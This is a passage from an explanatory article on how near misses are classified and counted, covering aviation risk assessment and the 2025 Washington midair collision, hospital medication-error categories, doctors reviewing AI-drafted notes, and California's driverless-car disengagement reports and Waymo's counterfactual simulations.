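ERC also applies only to past events. For continuing hazards, the ARMS group devised a companion method, Safety Issue Risk Assessment. It multiplies how often a triggering event occurs by how often the barriers fail, much as chemical engineers multiply demands by the probability of failure. In the group's example, the trigger occurs once in 100,000 flights, and the barriers meant to avoid a dangerous state and those meant to recover from it each fail one time in ten, which gives one accident in ten million flights.

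This calculation can also include luck. In another of the group's examples, maintenance workers have cross-connected an aircraft's flight controls. The analysts count the chance that the fault affects only the side of the pilot who isn't flying as part of the recovery barrier. An airline that treats this chance as a safeguard will credit itself with protection that nobody designed.

The last complaint is that nobody maintains the method. ICAO notes that no one has reviewed it since 2010, and the ARMS Working Group's *ARMS Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* confirms that the group has finished its work and plans no more. This matters mainly to airlines that still use the original. The European Commission backs the European scheme, which Chakib says follows ERC's core principles.

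### Washington: thousands of encounters on record

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, released its final report in February 2026 (Axios, *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say*, 2026). The board's chairwoman had already given its analysis to Congress.

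The investigators found a long record of earlier encounters. KBIA (2025) reports that from October 2021 to December 2024, the airport had 944,179 commercial operations and 15,214 "close-proximity events" between commercial airplanes and helicopters. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The total is about 390 a month, which matches the rate that Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gives for aircraft within one nautical mile of each other and 400 feet vertically. Separate radar data showed 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes from 2018 to early 2025.

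The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, had most of this information. FlightGlobal quotes Homendy as saying the FAA could have used the data "any time". An FAA system that automatically flags risky operations generated 874 reports for the area around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff reviewed them and classified none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers made several reports of close calls in the same period.

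The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, but aircraft near the airport could pass very close to each other within the rules. If a helicopter pilot reported having an airplane in sight, the controller could approve "visual separation", which made the pilot responsible for keeping clear. Such an encounter would pass a compliance check even if the pilot was looking at the wrong airplane.

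ERC's second question would have led reviewers to ask what else was protecting the aircraft, and on the route where they collided, very little was. A helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet, over the eastern shoreline, would have been only about 75 feet below an airplane approaching runway 33. Cockpit collision-avoidance systems do not tell a descending crew to climb or dive when the airplane is below 900 feet. The controllers' conflict alert was audible during 18 of their transmissions in the half hour before the crash, and Homendy cites research estimating that 81% to 87% of such alerts are a nuisance.

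On the night of the accident the alert sounded, and the jet's crew received a traffic warning about 20 seconds before the collision. The cockpit system did not instruct them to maneuver, which the NTSB describes as operating as designed. The instructor pilot on the helicopter twice told the controller that its crew had the jet in sight. The NTSB thought that years of visual separation working as expected had made it harder for controllers to notice when it didn't. Psychologists have studied a related effect in experiments on near misses.

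Scoring the encounters might not have been enough to prevent the accident, since controllers at the airport already understood the danger. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or closing that part of the route, and they repeated the proposal in later years without success. The FAA also refused to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, saying the term applied to surface movements. The NTSB's probable cause for the accident included the failure to act on such recommendations and to review routes and available data.

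The NTSB has asked the FAA to write an objective definition of a close encounter, publish a database of them, and promptly tell the people involved. Helicopter operators around Washington were largely unaware that their helicopters had been setting off collision warnings in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

Defining near collisions by distance would remove the discretion that led to none of the 874 reports being classed as one. It would not separate safeguards from luck, because the crews of two aircraft 400 feet apart may have each other in sight or may both be unaware. Most of the 15,214 encounters were probably not lucky escapes, and nobody can now say how many were. But an analyst could have used distance to pick out the closest encounters and then asked the crews what they had seen and when. The 85 closest averaged about two a month. Under the European scheme,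 any of them in which a jet of this size avoided a collision by luck or a last-second swerve would have scored at least S1, which is worth 50,000 and falls in the red band.

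## Hospitals: errors caught in time and errors that did no harm

Hospitals sort harmless errors by whether they reached the patient, a simpler test than the ones aviation analysts use. A wrong dose has not reached the patient if a pharmacist notices it and has the doctor correct it, but it has if a nurse gives it and the patient is fine.

### The NCC MERP index

NCC MERP (2022), the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention, publishes an index that sorts drug errors into nine categories.

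| Category | What happened | Group |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have caused an error | No error |
| B | An error occurred but did not reach the patient | Error, no harm |
| C | The error reached the patient but did no harm | Error, no harm |
| D | The error reached the patient, who needed monitoring to confirm that it did no harm, or an intervention to prevent harm | Error, no harm |
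| E to H | The error may have contributed to harm, from temporary harm to an emergency that required life support | Error, harm |
| I | The error may have contributed to the patient's death | Error, death |

Suppose a doctor orders 50 mg of a blood-pressure drug for a woman who should have 5 mg. If the pharmacist questions the order, the event is category B. If the nurse gives the 50 mg and the woman sleeps through the night as usual, it is category C. If someone spots the mistake an hour later and the staff check her blood pressure until morning, it is category D. If she faints and needs fluids, it is category E.

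A missed dose counts as an error that reached the patient, so a forgotten antibiotic can't be category B. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's example of category C is failing to order a multivitamin when a patient is admitted. Its example of category D is ordering the regular form of the heart drug metoprolol instead of the slow-release form the patient should have had.

### Near misses in other schemes

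The World Health Organization makes the same distinction. *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety* (Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues, 2009) illustrates the WHO definitions with a unit of blood meant for someone else. If a nurse connects the blood to the wrong patient's line and someone notices before the infusion starts, it is a near miss. If the blood goes in and happens to be compatible, it is a no-harm incident. If the patient has a reaction and dies, it is a harmful incident.

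The Common Formats, AHRQ's standard forms for reporting patient safety events, also define a near miss as an event that did not reach the patient. Any event that did reach a patient is an "incident", and a separate scale records the harm. AHRQ's *Network of Patient Safety Databases Chartbook, 2023* (2023) explains that this scale measures the harm left after staff have tried to limit it. An overdose that a doctor reversed with an antidote could therefore get the same harm rating as one that the patient tolerated. An online AHRQ primer defines a near miss more broadly, as an event in which the patient escapes harm "either through luck or early detection".

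England used to make the distinction with a yes-or-no question. Under NHS England's *Degree of harm FAQ* (2019), a harmless incident was either "impact prevented", as when a nurse double-checks a patient's identity and withholds someone else's medicine, or "impact not prevented", as when a patient gets two paracetamol tablets instead of one. The service that replaced this system grades both as no harm. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* asks staff to describe in free text how someone identified the problem and how the intervention protected the patient. A good description is more useful than a yes-or-no answer, but an analyst has to read every description to count the errors that were caught in time.

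The schemes also differ on errors caught by patients. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety Definitions* classifies a wrong pill as an incident if the patient recognizes and refuses it, but as a near miss if a nurse finds the mistake before handing over the pill. The newer English guidance counts it as prevented harm when a patient queries an invitation to the wrong procedure. Few hospitals formally give patients the job of checking, so under the English guidance a hospital may get credit for a safeguard it did not design.

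### What the line misses

The line between B and C roughly separates harm that the hospital's checks prevented from harm that the patient's body prevented. It is useful because staff can usually tell on the day which side an event falls on. But it does not match the distinction between safeguards and luck, as these invented cases show.

| Event | Category | What prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|
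| Pharmacist queries an overdose | B | A safeguard |
| Patient goes home before the first wrong dose is due | B | Luck |
| Nurse gives an overdose and the patient tolerates it | C | Luck |
| Nurse gives an overdose, and staff monitor the patient and find nothing wrong | D | Luck |
| Nurse gives an overdose and a doctor gives the antidote in time | D | A safeguard that worked after the error had reached the patient |

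Category D is the more serious problem because it covers both monitoring that finds nothing wrong and an antidote that saves a life. *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* says the index shows whether anyone intervened to prevent harm, but for category D a reader can't tell without the description of the incident.

Category B also doesn't show how close the error came to reaching the patient. An error queried by a pharmacist two days before the dose and one discovered by a nurse at the bedside are both B, whereas in the aviation schemes an early catch scores much lower than a last-second one.

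Some catches are also hard to credit to any check. Lean Blog's *Outcome Bias, Near Misses, and Two Vials of Vecuronium* retells an unverified story that a nurse posted anonymously on Reddit. She was mixing what she believed was vancomycin, an antibiotic, in a busy emergency department. Something seemed off, and she saw that the bottle was vecuronium, a drug that paralyzes the muscles. It was among eight or ten antibiotic bottles of the same size, with the same color label. Twenty years later she still couldn't say what had made her stop, and she called it as much luck as skill.

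This is a B, and a nurse's check of the label is a real safeguard. But the check might well not work again on a busier night, so this catch is weak evidence that it is reliable, like a classifier's block when the score barely clears the threshold.

*Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* (As'ad, 2026) proposes recording how each event was detected, as human, alarm, patient or chance. This would separate some lucky catches from the rest, although two people could easily code the vecuronium story differently, and As'ad notes that staff would need training to answer consistently. As'ad illustrates the proposed framework with synthetic data.

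### Where two Boston hospitals caught their errors

The best-known figures on errors caught in time come from *Incidence of Adverse Drug Events and Potential Adverse Drug Events* (Bates 1995). The study covers all 4,031 adult admissions to 11 wards and intensive care units at two Boston teaching hospitals, Brigham and Women's and Massachusetts General, over six months in 1993. Nurse investigators visited at least daily, asked staff about errors and read every patient's chart, rather than waiting for incident reports. Two reviewers then independently classified each event.

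Researchers in one hospital study found 247 injuries from drugs and judged 28% of them preventable. They also found 194 potential injuries, errors that could have injured someone but did not, because someone intercepted them or by chance. Extrapolating from the units they sampled, they estimated 6.5 injuries and 5.5 potential injuries per 100 nonobstetric admissions.

Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995), in *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, traced 70 preventable injuries and 194 potential ones to 334 errors. There were more errors than events because some events involved errors at more than one stage.

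| Stage of the error | Errors | Intercepted | Not intercepted, no injury | Injury | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's order | 130 | 63 | 26 | 41 | 48% |
| Transcription | 40 | 13 | 25 | 2 | 33% |
| Pharmacy dispensing | 38 | 13 | 21 | 4 | 34% |
| Nurse's administration | 126 | 2 | 84 | 40 | 2% |
| All | 334 | 91 | 156 | 87 | 27% |

Bates gives the same 48% for ordering but 0% for administration. The small difference from Leape and colleagues' figure for administration probably arises because they assigned some events to several stages.

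Of the 247 errors that injured nobody, staff intercepted 91, and the other 156 did no harm by luck. Among the errors that got through, 61% of ordering errors injured the patient (41 of 67), compared with 32% of administration errors (40 of 124). Leape and colleagues note that errors of timing or frequency seldom caused injury, whereas the wrong dose or the wrong choice of drug often did.

Nurses made 86% of the catches and pharmacists 12%. After a doctor writes an order, someone transcribes it, a pharmacist fills it and a nurse gives the drug, and each of them may notice that the order is wrong. After the nurse gives the drug, nobody is left to intercept an error. The table therefore doesn't show that nurses are good at spotting other people's errors and careless about their own.

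A simple model comes close to the real figures. It assumes that an order goes through three later checks, a transcription two, a dispensed drug one and an administered dose none, and that each check independently catches one error in five. The hospital would then intercept 49% of ordering errors (1 − 0.8³), 36% of transcription errors, 20% of dispensing errors and no administration errors. The model is far off only for dispensing, where the one remaining check, the nurse at the bedside, evidently caught more than one error in five.

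The same pattern holds within a single type of error. Staff intercepted 70% of wrong doses that began with the doctor's order (35 of 50) but only 6% of those that began at administration (2 of 34). The share of errors caught therefore mostly reflects how many checks remained after the error and how good they were. A hospital that wants to catch more administration errors has to add a check after the nurse picks up the drug, such as a scanner that compares the label with the patient's wristband.

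Adding checks helps less when they all depend on the same information. One of the hospitals expected doctors, pharmacists and nurses each to check for allergies, and as many as six people might record an allergy in different parts of the chart. But the pharmacists knew only about allergies written on the orders, and staff rarely copied them there. The checks missed about a third of the orders for drugs to which the patient had a known allergy.

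The number of intercepted errors can also rise because people or software are making more errors. When one hospital moved its drug orders onto computers in the 1990s, intercepted errors that could have caused injury rose from 15.8 per 1,000 patient-days to 31.3 and then 59.4. Nearly all of the later ones were dose errors with potassium chloride, and after the hospital revised its potassium ordering screens, the rate fell to 0.5. Similar errors that nobody intercepted fell throughout, from 4.7 to zero. Someone who saw only the intercepted errors could have read the first rise as better checking or as worse prescribing. A trial of computerized ordering, *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention (1998)*, avoided this problem by using serious errors that got past every check as its main outcome.

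### Doctors checking AI-written text

Hospitals now use AI models to draft replies to patients' messages, and AI scribes to listen to consultations and write the clinical notes. The doctor reads, corrects and signs each draft. If a drafted reply contains an error, one person can still catch it before it reaches the patient, as with a dispensing error in Boston. When the doctor writes the reply alone, nobody is left to catch an error. A programmer who approves an AI agent's commands one by one is often, like the doctor reading a draft, the last person who can catch a mistake.

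Human review removes many errors, but not all. The review article *For the record* cites a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, so about one in eight remained. Speech recognition is an older technology that transcribes what someone said, and its mistakes are often odd words that are easy to notice, whereas a language model's mistakes are usually fluent. Sarah Preum, a computer scientist at Dartmouth, says that AI "can sound like a doctor but not think like one".

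Omissions are the hardest errors to catch. The simulation studies in *For the record* suggest that this is because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a study of AI summaries of patients' records in one group of hospitals, found that missing information was the main problem and harder to detect than invented information. A doctor may well notice an allergy that the patient doesn't have, but is less likely to notice that a real one has been left out, because the summary still reads normally.

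How often doctors use or change AI-drafted replies to patients can be a misleading measure of their checking. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication (2025)* examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals at a New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts, but the software wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that, in real use, few clinicians adopted the drafts and nearly all the drafts needed editing.

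None of these figures measures how often doctors catch errors. A doctor may ignore a draft without reading it or change it only to make it friendlier, and a draft sent unchanged may have been correct. To measure how often doctors miss errors, researchers have to know which drafts contain them, for instance by planting some.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. They evaluated 356 of the notes for wrongly included material, omissions, inventions and bias, and rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it might have caused if nobody had corrected it. This rating is nearly the same as the first question in aviation's Event Risk Classification, and a hospital that records it can tell a caught spelling mistake from a caught overdose. The ratings cover only errors that the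 physicians noticed, so they don't measure how many were missed.

Checking also takes time. In one simulation that *For the record* cites, clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a drafted note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers compared AI replies with real ones using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. They concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. A doctor who is short of time can send the draft unedited, and the log would show it as a success.

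### Catches that nobody writes down

In a hospital, the person who catches an error usually decides whether to record it, whereas a chemical plant's control system logs a trip automatically. Hewitt and Chreim (2015), in *Fix and forget or fix and report*, interviewed 40 staff at a teaching hospital in Ontario, including doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and found that when they caught a problem, most fixed it on the spot and did not report it.

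One nurse described picking up the wrong bag of intravenous fluid during a hectic shift, noticing and putting it back. She had heard that this was a near miss and needed a report, but "we would drown in paperwork if we did that, right?" Another staff member described doctors writing orders in the wrong patient's chart, which nurses dealt with by phoning the doctor. Staff sometimes also failed to report errors that had reached the patient. A resident recalled a patient who got short-acting insulin instead of long-acting. The team noticed early and checked the patient's blood sugar, which was fine, and the resident saw no need to report the error. It would be category D under the NCC MERP index.

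The nurse with the bag of fluid has a point. Reporting every bag put back on the shelf would take time away from patients, and nobody would read most of the reports. Hewitt and Chreim reply that fixing and forgetting also takes time, because the same problems return. They cite an earlier study in which nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to system failures that the hospital could have removed.

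Unreported catches distort the record in two ways. Suppose nurses on a ward pick up the wrong vial 100 times in a year, notice the mistake 90 times and miss it 10 times. They report nine of the catches and eight of the misses. The nurse's check failed in eight of the 17 logged events, so it seems to fail 47% of the time when the true figure is 10%. The log also shows 17 wrong vials instead of 100. A manager who relied on it would underestimate both the reliability of the nurses' checks and the problems with how the ward stores its drugs.

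As'ad finds that fear, workload and reporting culture suppress reports of near misses more than reports of harm. This makes the large databases hard to interpret. Relias Media's *MedMARx report may aid in error prevention* describes a US collection of 41,296 drug errors from 2000, of which 97% did no harm and 31% did not reach the patient. In AHRQ's collection of 2,262,668 reports, 73% were incidents that reached a patient. AHRQ warns that nobody can calculate rates from its figures, because reporting is voluntary and the number of patients at risk is usually unknown.

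It is also uncertain how much additional reporting would help. Woodier, in a thesis on near misses in several industries, found limited evidence that learning from them had made anyone safer. People often assume that it does because they believe near misses and accidents have the same causes. A hospital that only wants to know how well its checks work does not need every nurse to report every catch. It could send someone to a few wards each day for a month to ask about catches and read the charts, as the Boston researchers did. Even they missed some. Leape and colleagues point out that if a nurse heard an error in a telephone order and the doctor corrected it before she wrote it down, the catch left no record.

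## Driverless cars: reports of human drivers taking over

Hospital staff seldom write down the errors they catch. For twelve years, though, California required companies testing driverless cars on public roads to report each time a person had to take over for safety reasons while a test car was driving itself. Campaigners and some researchers used these reports to rank the companies. The state replaced the reports in April 2026.

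### What California counted as a disengagement

A test car normally carries a trained employee in the driver's seat, who watches the road and can take the wheel at any moment. The old rule, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode either because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take "immediate manual control". For cars with nobody in the driver's seat, the second reason was the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

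Each company sent the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a yearly report. For every disengagement, the report gave the type of road, whether the car had a driver at the time, and a plain-language account of the cause. It also recorded who or what began the disengagement: the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger. Separately, it listed the miles each car drove itself each month.

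A disengagement is usually an intercepted event, and the entry for who began it is especially useful because it shows which safeguard noticed the problem. If a car's laser sensor stops working, the car sounds an alert and the driver takes the wheel, then both the car's self-check and the driver worked. If the car starts to turn across the path of a cyclist it has not detected and the driver grabs the wheel, then the self-check missed the problem and the driver was the last safeguard.

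The reports recorded harm that drivers averted, but not harm averted by luck. If a car runs a red light at an empty junction and the driver doesn't notice, there is no disengagement or collision to report.

This makes it hard to say how reliable the drivers were. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites an earlier study of the California data that found one accident per 178 disengagements. That ratio, about 0.6%, understates how often drivers failed, because many of the 178 situations would have ended harmlessly without a takeover, and the count omits the times when a driver should have taken over and didn't.

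### How miles per disengagement became a ranking

Dividing a company's miles by its disengagements gives a single number that anyone can compare. Automotive Fleet reported Google's announcement that its cars had gone from 785 miles per disengagement in late 2014 to 5,318 a year later, for takeovers that needed immediate manual control. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, compared a later report by Waymo, Google's driverless-car company, with one by the parts maker Delphi. Waymo had 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles, or about one every 5,100 miles, and Delphi had 178 in 3,125 miles, or about one every 18.

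Researchers also compared companies' disengagement rates. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) put Waymo and Cruise at about 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles over two years, Pony AI at 0.2 and Zoox at 0.6. In June 2026, *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* still called the California data one of the most reliable long-term public sources on how dependable these systems are. It took Waymo's rate to be one disengagement per 60,000 miles and equated this with a potential accident every 750,000 to 3 million miles. That assumes that one in every 13 to 50 takeovers prevented an accident, a proportion that cannot be worked out from the disengagement reports.

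The early reports show that companies interpreted the rule differently. The mileages and counts below come from ITS International's *Autonomous car data released*, and the last column is the ratio of the two.

| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch | 942 | 625 | 1.5 |
| Nissan | 1,485 | 106 | 14 |
| Delphi | 16,662 | about 397 | 42 |

Bosch described all 625 of its disengagements as planned tests of the technology. Delphi included 28 precautionary ones, made when pedestrians or cyclists were nearby. Other companies left out events that look more serious. *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*, a copy of an article from The Verge, describes a Cruise car that ran a red light in San Francisco after its safety driver took control to avoid blocking a crosswalk. Cruise didn't report it because, on its reading of the reporting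 rule, the driver hadn't taken over out of concern for safety or because the system had failed. Both Bosch and Cruise could argue that they were following the rule.

Routes affect the reported rate as much as definitions do. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) objects that the data do not show what types of road the cars drove on. Under the rule, companies did have to report the type of road at each disengagement, but they reported miles only as monthly totals, so nobody could work out a rate for city streets or for freeways. A company could improve its rate by moving its cars from a crowded downtown to a quiet suburb. The law firm Fenwick argues in *Autonomous vehicle reporting data is driving AV innovation right off the road* that the metric rewards this, and that it favors road testing over simulations that may teach engineers more.

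The number of miles per disengagement also depends on the instructions that drivers receive. Suppose a company's cars drive 100,000 miles in a year, and its drivers, who have orders to take over whenever they feel any doubt, do so 50 times, or once every 2,000 miles. The next year the company asks them to wait a little longer, so that engineers can see what the software would do, and they take over 10 times over the same distance. The figure rises fivefold to 10,000 miles, although the software is the same and the people on the road are probably in more danger. It would also rise if the drivers had come to trust the car and were paying less attention.

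*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that how well people supervise a car changes in complicated ways as the car improves, so a trend in disengagements mixes changes in the software with changes in the drivers. It calls treating the disengagement rate as a measure of safety wrong and potentially dangerous, partly because doing so gives companies a reason to improve the rate instead of the car. To use the data properly, an analyst would have to track the software, the drivers' ability to supervise it and the car's own safety systems together.

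The companies agreed, at least once the rankings had become well known. *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*, a copy of a later Verge article, quotes Waymo as saying that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology, even though Waymo then had one of the best rates in the state. According to a news report on Consumer Watchdog's website, Google had already said in its first report that it was testing to learn about the software, not to keep disengagements low.

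More usefully, Google judged in the same report that 13 of the drivers' 69 takeovers for safety reasons had prevented the car from touching another object. It judged that the other 56 events would have ended harmlessly anyway.

### Re-running the moment without the driver

To find out whether harm would have followed, a company can reconstruct the moment in a simulator and let the software carry on driving. Engineers call this counterfactual simulation. The fullest public account is by Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, all of them Waymo employees. It is now mainly of historical interest as a record of Waymo's cars, since it describes software from 2019, but it explains the method step by step:

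1. Engineers load the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with its recorded sensor data. They run the software version that was in the car at the time and simulate the next few seconds.
2. They compare the simulated path with the recorded paths of nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. If the paths never overlap, they count no contact.
3. If the paths do overlap, they replace the other person's recorded path with a model of how someone would have braked or swerved, after a realistic delay.
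4. If the two still collide, they estimate from the speed and angle of the impact how badly it could have hurt someone.

Schwall and colleagues show why the third step is necessary. A car slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The test driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the simulation without the takeover, the car keeps slowing and the recorded vehicle behind hits it. But that vehicle kept its speed only because the test driver had sped up, and its driver would probably have braked if the car had kept slowing.

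They used the old software because engineers had improved the newer version by studying these same takeovers. Testing the newer version on them would not have shown how well it handles unfamiliar situations.

The paper covers just over 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona. Trained operators sat behind the wheel for all but 65,000 of them. The cars had 20 actual contacts with other road users, including trivial ones such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. In another 27 cases the driver took over and there was no contact, but the car did make contact when Waymo simulated the event without the takeover. In two of the 20 actual contacts, the driver had taken over and made the impact milder, so Waymo counted the simulated result instead.

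| Expected severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 14 | 16 |
| Possible minor injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Possible minor injury, with an airbag opening in either vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Anything worse | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **18** | **29** |

Counting only real contacts would have captured 20 of the 47 events and three of the eight most serious. In the worst simulated contact, another vehicle turned left across the Waymo car's path, and the impact came close to the next severity class. Waymo needed to know about the simulated contacts because it was about to remove the human drivers, the safeguard that had prevented most of the harm. Nearly all 47 events involved a mistake by another road user, though in four of the simulated contacts the Waymo car was turning right across a vehicle that was trying to pass it on the inside.

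The simulation also shows how much the disengagement rate depends on what counts as a disengagement. More than 99.9% of the takeovers Waymo simulated led to no contact. Since the other 0.1% or less included 29 contacts, there must have been more than 29,000 takeovers, or at least one every 210 miles. Waymo's reported rate in California for the same year was 0.076 per 1,000 miles, or about one every 13,000 miles. The roads were different, but most of the gap probably comes from the definition. Schwall and colleagues counted every time anyone turned the automated mode off, whereas California asked only for the times connected with safety.

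### Doubts about the simulated people

Engineers can reproduce a car's software almost exactly in a simulator, but they have to guess what the other people would have done. Waymo fitted its models to recordings of real drivers in collisions and near collisions, and simulated only a few seconds at a time, which leaves less room for error. But for the published results, the model gave a single response to each situation, whereas real people differ in how fast they react and whether they are looking at the road.

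Some of the 29 simulated collisions might never have happened. In one, a vehicle came toward the Waymo late at night in the wrong lane. In the simulation, the Waymo stopped and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the oncoming driver was badly impaired or exhausted and would not have swerved. That is plausible, but an alert driver who had made a wrong turn might have avoided the Waymo.

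Errors in the other direction could matter more, because Waymo classed so many takeovers as harmless. If one in a thousand of those 29,000 would have ended in contact, because the other driver was looking at a phone, the 29 extra contacts would double the simulated total. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error. They suggest giving each takeover a probability of contact instead of a yes or no, which would solve the problem but make the calculation more complex.

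The order of the steps adds a further bias, because Waymo reconsidered the other person's behavior only when the paths overlapped. Suppose a test driver takes over and sounds the horn, and a pedestrian who was about to step off the curb stays put. In the simulation, the car drives past a pedestrian who is standing still. The paths don't overlap, so the takeover is recorded as unnecessary, even though the pedestrian stood still because of it.

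*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes closed-course tests that Waymo uses to check its simulator, for example to confirm that the simulated car brakes as hard as the real one. These tests don't check the simulator's models of the people around the car. Those models are proprietary, so outsiders can read Waymo's conclusions about each event but can't re-run the simulations. Waymo also warns that 6.1 million miles is far too few to draw useful conclusions about how often severe injuries would occur.

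For a company deciding whether to remove its drivers, a simulation with these faults is still much better than a raw count of takeovers. It is less suitable for filtering what the public sees, because the company would be using a private model to decide which of its own failures mattered.

### What replaced the disengagement report

On April 28, 2026, California adopted new rules for driverless cars, which a California State Assembly briefing paper calls the most significant update since 2018. The DMV dropped disengagement reports because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The industry had opposed expanding the reports and argued that other measures were more closely connected with safety. The text of the old rule covered only deactivations of the autonomous mode related to failures or safety, but the department describes it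 as covering any deactivation, including routine ones. Companies like Bosch did, however, report planned tests.

For test cars with a driver, California DMV's *Order to Adopt* replaces the earlier reports with a monthly report of system failures. A company must report each time a test driver took over in response to a malfunction that kept the car from reliably doing its share of the driving. Companies must report these "irrespective of the results of simulations", so a company can't leave one out because its simulator predicted no crash. The requirement began 120 days after the rules took effect, or late August 2026 if they took effect on the day of adoption.

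Companies must also report:

- **Miles**, every month, separately for cars with and without a driver.
- **Immobilizations**, when a driverless test car gets stuck, with how long it stood there, how it was moved, and whether it was on rail tracks or in the way of emergency crews.
- **Hard braking** by the automated system on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. The threshold is a loss of at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph) at a rate above 5 meters per second squared, for at least half a second.

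The braking report is the best addition, because it records when the car itself acted to prevent a collision. It gives the distance to the object and the closing speed. A car 20 meters from a truck and closing at 10 meters per second had two seconds left, while one 60 meters away at the same speed had six. Analysts can therefore rank these events by how close they came to a collision, roughly as aviation analysts rank events by the safeguards that remained. The report also has an entry for braking when the system recognized no object, which helps separate false alarms from cases where braking was needed.

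The system-failure report is narrower than the one it replaced, as some invented events with test cars show.

| Event | Old disengagement report | New reports |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor fails and the driver takes over | Yes | Yes, as a system failure |
| Every part is working, but the car heads for a cyclist and the driver swerves | Yes | Only if the company counts the software's mistake as a malfunction |
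| Someone drives toward the car in the wrong lane and the test driver steers clear | Yes, if safety required it | Probably not |
| The car brakes hard by itself for a cyclist on a 40 mph road | No | Yes, as hard braking |
| The car runs a red light at an empty junction and the driver doesn't notice | No | Only if a police officer sees it and issues a notice |

In the second and third rows, the driver caught the problem, as in many of the simulated collisions in Waymo's paper. Some companies may report such cases, because the causes they can list for a system failure include software issues and the actions of other road users. But the rule again leaves room for judgment about what counts. The new form also no longer records who began the takeover, so a reader can't tell whether the car detected its own failure or the driver had to. The department can ask for more detail about any event, but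 only if it already knows about the event.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that the DMV itself presented the old reports as records of each company's activity, not as a comparison between companies. A count of system failures per mile would be just as easy to turn into a ranking, and that ranking would still compare companies that drive different routes.

### Robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat

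A commercial robotaxi usually has no driver to take over. Among commercial vehicles, California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires takeover reports only for those with a person in the driver's seat, ready to step in. Robotaxi companies report miles and immobilizations quarterly, and collisions on the federal schedule.

Remote staff now do part of the job that test drivers did. The rules distinguish a remote driver, who steers or brakes the car from elsewhere, from a remote assistant, who gives the car information or a new goal while it drives itself. A remote driver needs a state permit and a clean driving record. The DMV first proposed permits for assistants too, but dropped the idea after companies objected that assistants don't drive. It also accepted that permits would be a burden because staff turnover is so high. Companies must still train assistants, keep records of which requests each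 one may answer, and explain to the DMV how they decide how many to have on duty.

These requirements show whether a company has the safeguard, but not how often it works. If a remote assistant sees on camera that a robotaxi is about to follow a row of cones into a trench and reroutes it, that is as much an intercepted event as a test driver grabbing the wheel, but the reports on collisions, immobilizations and miles have no place for it. Remote help appears in those reports mainly when a car is already stuck, because the company must then say whether an assistant tried to move it. A new state law, SB 1246, will require stronger operator support from 2028 and allow fines of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

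In November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its robotaxis had driven through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The department found that they posed an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Under the new rules, that finding requires a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep operating, even if nobody has been hurt yet. But the department has to learn of such events first, and if a robotaxi drives through a construction zone without a collision or immobilization, the quarterly reports will show only the miles.

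## Experiments on how people read a lucky escape

People who read near-miss reports from plants, airlines, hospitals and car companies already know that nobody got hurt. Psychologists have tested how much knowing the outcome changes people's judgment, usually by giving different groups the same short story with different endings.

### The same decision with a good or a bad result

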